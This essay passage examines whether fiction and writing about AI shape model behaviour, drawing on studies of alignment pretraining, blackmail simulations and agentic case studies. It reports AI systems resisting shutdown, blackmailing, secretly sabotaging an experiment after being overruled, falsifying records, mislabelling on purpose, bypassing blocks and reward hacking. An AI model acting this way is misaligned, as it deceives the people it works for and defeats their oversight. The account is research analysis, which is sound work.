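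Models can also become more like each other without becoming more like us. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that models selected from 120 web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. The median agreement score was 0.093 between two models, compared with 0.040 between two readers. Agreement between models rose from 0.056 for two from 2024 to 0.178 for two from 2026, yet no model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. Highlighting reflects people's interests more than their values, but the result shows why growing agreement between models isn't enough to establish that they are becoming more humanlike.

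Researchers could better test value convergence by training equally capable models on writing that expresses very different values, giving them the same post-training, and comparing their preferences. If the models still agreed, intelligence or post-training would explain the agreement better than shared text. If they disagreed, the values of future AI would depend heavily on what developers chose to train it on. Shared text may help people who want AI to have human values, since it offers a way to pass them on, but we can't learn from models trained on it what a mind that had never read human writing would want.

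## Experiments in which stories about AI change the AI

Fiction makes up a very large share of some models' training data, according to *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), which cites analyses of open models such as Meta's LLaMA. A story about a murderous computer can therefore influence AI models as well as mislead its audience. A model that trains on the story learns how an AI character tends to behave, and its developers later ask it to play one. If the model draws on HAL in that role, viewers who expected real AI to act like HAL will be partly right, and the film will be one of the reasons.

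### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the theorems about power-seeking, raised this possibility in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). An AI system is misaligned when it acts against what its developers or users intend, such as by deceiving them to avoid shutdown. Turner hypothesises that a model trained to predict text about powerful AI with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. His example was a blog post, so the hypothesis covers serious warnings about AI as well as fiction such as *The Terminator*.

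For stories about AI to change a model, the model has to apply what it has read about AI to itself. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. A model that has read many accounts of AIs lying to stay switched on might likewise start lying when told that it is an AI.

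Turner told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that AI systems misbehave in roughly the ways people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the behaviour, they may have been correct, or researchers may only look for the misbehaviour they expect. In a comment on the article, a science fiction writer defended the view that the predictions were correct, arguing that fictional and real AIs both resist shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal.

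### One model, four sets of reading

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing matters by training language models from scratch and varying the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable settings) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text from which a filter had removed most writing about AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs in high-stakes situations did the wrong thing in one set of documents and the right thing in the other. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, film synopses and passages of science fiction.

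The models then answered 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the documents also affected choices in situations they didn't cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column covers the questions with matching documents, after the models had been through post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

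| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text with AI discourse filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned examples | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples helped far more than filtering did, including on the held-out questions. Filtering still had a substantial effect, and a lack of information about AI doesn't explain it alone, because random guessing would select the misaligned action half the time. Bad examples made only a small difference, and none on the held-out questions. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so the rise from 45% to 51% could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

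All four models then went through the same post-training. Surprisingly, the model that had read misaligned examples now did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training, perhaps because the model learns to recognise it more clearly. They didn't test this explanation.

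The timing of the misaligned examples also mattered. Adding them only during the last 9% of pretraining raised the rate of misaligned choices to 67%, and adding them only in the final 1% raised it to 74%. Both models were trained on about a tenth as many invented documents as the model that received them throughout. After post-training, their rates were still 42% and 43%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. These late additions are better evidence for Turner's hypothesis than the main comparison, because they raised misalignment on the held-out questions too.

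Picking an answer in a quiz is very different from acting. The questions mainly measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do. GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time as a helpful and harmless assistant, but 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. It could tell the two actions apart, and its choice depended on its persona.

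### Blackmail and better stories

Anthropic has run experiments on more capable models that act as agents, reading messages and using tools. Its *Agentic misalignment* (2025) described simulations in which models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. All the people were fictional, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use.

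*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail. The model's assigned goal was to serve American interests, and it wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". It treats survival as a means to its goal, as skluug's Skynet does, and doesn't mention fear of death. However, a model's explanation may not match what happens inside it, as Claude's mistaken account of how it adds numbers shows.

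Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 did this mainly because of a gap in its safety training, rather than because some part of post-training had accidentally encouraged it. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, with no tools to use. They think that Claude, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with the behaviour that pretraining had taught it to expect from AIs.

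A different test, involving sabotage of cancer research, gave this explanation some support. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name Claude apparently evoked the character that Anthropic had trained, although the model still misbehaved fairly often under that name.

If Claude learned how to behave from stories about AI, better stories might change its behavior. Kutasov and colleagues generated 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should think and act. None of the stories specifically targeted blackmail. The researchers trained one model on the stories and then on ordinary chats, and another on the chats alone. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less on tests that gave it an incentive to do wrong.

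With a larger collection of positive stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories showed characters setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, and narrated their thoughts as well as their actions. Adding about 12,000 stories of this kind to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the psychological detail matters, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

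Tice and colleagues also tested two collections of fiction. One consisted of public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, had a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other consisted of 28,872 stories about a virtuous character identified only by a special symbol. Both helped much less than the invented documents, which closely resembled the test questions and spent fewer words on scenery. A 6.9-billion-parameter model may also be too small to apply a lesson from a novel to a decision about its own successor.

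### Did bad stories do the harm?

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. The success of their stories doesn't establish this, because stories could improve Claude's behavior even if it had learned those expectations elsewhere.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which it gives thoughtful advice to a person facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations improved Claude's behaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of practice at resisting temptations like those in the tests. The conversations were not stories about AI, so a remedy can work without replacing whatever caused the problem.

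To test whether fiction is the cause, researchers would have to remove only the fiction about AI. The filter that Tice and colleagues used was much broader. It removed any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, as well as any that mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic, several AI safety organisations or technical terms such as "large language models". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including a podcast transcript that advertised a networking course and then speculated about war with another intelligent species. The fall from 45% to 31% therefore shows the effect of removing nearly all writing about AI. The invented documents can't isolate the effect of fiction either, because they mixed science fiction with news and research.

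Some evidence suggests that nonfiction about AI can also change how models behave. Transformer reports that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, probably because it had been trained on published transcripts of the experiments. Anthropic had to take extra measures to stop it. In January 2025, Anthropic reported that a model became more likely to reward hack (get a high score by cheating) after training on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Safety researchers may therefore have contributed to the problem as much as novelists have.

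Researchers could separate the effects of fiction about AI, news about AI, and safety research by training otherwise identical models, each with one of the three left out of its training data. If hostile stories are the main cause, removing the fiction should help most.

### Stories about people

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of stories, although all the characters are human. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes rude and the helper responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. In the rest, both stay polite and the advice is good.

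The researchers then tested the model as an ordinary assistant, on topics absent from the stories. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where users insulted it and in none where they stayed polite. A model given only the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users, so stories in general were not the cause.

Models can also pick up preferences that no character states. In another experiment, the helpers always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hinted through their body language that they enjoyed or disliked the work. The model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 66% of the time after reading about helpers who seemed to enjoy the work, 16% after reading about helpers who seemed to dislike it, and 43% after reading neutral narration.

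Some characters influence the AI more than others. The researchers trained models on stories in which helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. They also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. It was also more influenced by characters whose sweatshirts or mugs linked them to elite universities, in otherwise identical stories.

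A polite human adviser who secretly betrays a client may influence an AI assistant more than the snarling robot villain people usually worry about, because the adviser resembles the assistant more. But *Story Imprinting* did not compare human characters with AI characters, so a polite machine like HAL could have more influence than either.

Unlike published fiction, the stories had little plot, and the models were trained on them after post-training, usually as examples of the assistant's own writing. The experiments show that stories can change an assistant's behaviour, but a novel among billions of other pages could have a much smaller effect.

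### Reasons to expect a small effect

Critics say that publishing scenarios about misaligned AI, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, could make them come true. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group replies that post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude 4, for example, mostly behaved like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be. It also seemed to share the company's interest in animal welfare, which is rare among fictional robots.

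The group expects post-training to matter even more as companies train models to solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. It thinks this training could produce a drive to succeed at any cost, even without the influence of fiction. It cites a coding agent from the company Replit that edited a file after being told not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block and then tried to persuade users to make the change.

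AI Futures Project also argues that one more story would add a negligible amount to the training data, and that Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking used unusually concentrated documents. Even then, simple further training removed most of the effect. If stories turned out to matter, developers could leave out the harmful ones or add a million about AIs that cooperate with people.

This reply predates the experiments by Tice's and Kutasov's teams, and Claude 4 now looks like a less reassuring example because it belongs to the model family that resorted to blackmail. Kutasov's explanation fits both observations. Claude mostly behaved as Anthropic intended in chats, which its safety training covered, but as an agent it could fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. A commenter on the group's post had made much the same point. The argument about one more story is sound, but Turner's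 hypothesis is about the combined effect of thousands of stories.

The group's claim that later training can erase the effect has better support. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), models chose ships for trading voyages. Before post-training, one model read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules even when it cost them money. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable, so the examples didn't show which motive to follow. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 2% of the training examples to favour profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

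In conversation, the model endorsed the charter about as often as before, so researchers who only asked about its principles would have missed the change.

Kutasov's team, by contrast, found that the benefits of documents about the constitution survived further training. That training rewarded harmless behaviour and so reinforced the documents' effect, whereas Baines and colleagues deliberately trained in the opposite direction. The influence of good stories may therefore weaken if developers later reward something else, and the same could be true of bad stories.

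Experiments on reward hacking also give mixed results. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes 2025 work in which Anthropic researchers found broader misbehaviour under realistic conditions in models that had learned to cheat. The misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers first trained the models on documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that about 56,000 similar documents did not protect a 70-billion-parameter model. In both cases the misbehaviour began with cheating on tasks, though what a model has read may affect whether it treats cheating as a sign of bad character.

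### Misbehaviour without a robot villain

If science fiction is the main source of misaligned behaviour, AI systems should mostly misbehave like fictional AIs. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) reports four case studies that allow a rough check. The researchers searched for serious failures in simulated workplaces, so their figures show what can happen in those scenarios rather than how often it happens in real use.

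The behavior closest to a familiar science fiction plot came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Working as a research agent, it objected to an experiment that it believed would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, but the project's leader overruled it. It then interfered with the experiment secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. A machine that deceives people to protect another machine would fit many science fiction films. Gemini acted even more like Skynet in a separate simulation, where it responded to a planned shutdown by secretly keeping a copy of its memory files.

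In another case, the founder of a failing company asked an AI agent to help him hide a suspicious payment from investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13 of 20 runs. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it removed the evidence when asked but later refused to invent the board's approval. It behaved more like an employee who doesn't ask enough questions than like a rebellious robot. In some other runs it made the opposite mistake and warned the investors without permission.

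The case least like those in robot films was a grading task, in which Claude models had to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. That AI had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments designed to distress AI systems, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers said that "non-compliant" labels would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When they said that "compliant" labels would be used this way instead, it gave the wrong label 17% of the time.

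In the last case, Claude Opus 4.5 discovered that its fictional employer was preparing to publish a misleading safety result. Managers dismissed its concerns, and the company went ahead. When the system blocked its email to outside auditors, Claude gave evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies. The whistleblower in this familiar plot is usually a person.

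Two of the four cases, the fraud and the grading, therefore have no obvious precedent among famous fictional AIs. This is only weak evidence against the idea that models simply re-enact films about robots, because almost any behaviour resembles some story once we know what to look for. Fiction also contains many human accomplices and whistleblowers, and *Story Imprinting* suggests that an assistant can learn from them too. It can also learn from news reports and court records, which describe the same kinds of people.

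The motives in these cases are mostly easy to understand. The models wrote about protecting other AIs, preventing harm and finishing their assigned work, which fits Carlsmith's observation that AI systems tend to misbehave for reasons people can recognise. These motives did not make the models obedient or honest, and several deceived the people they worked for because of values that many humans share.
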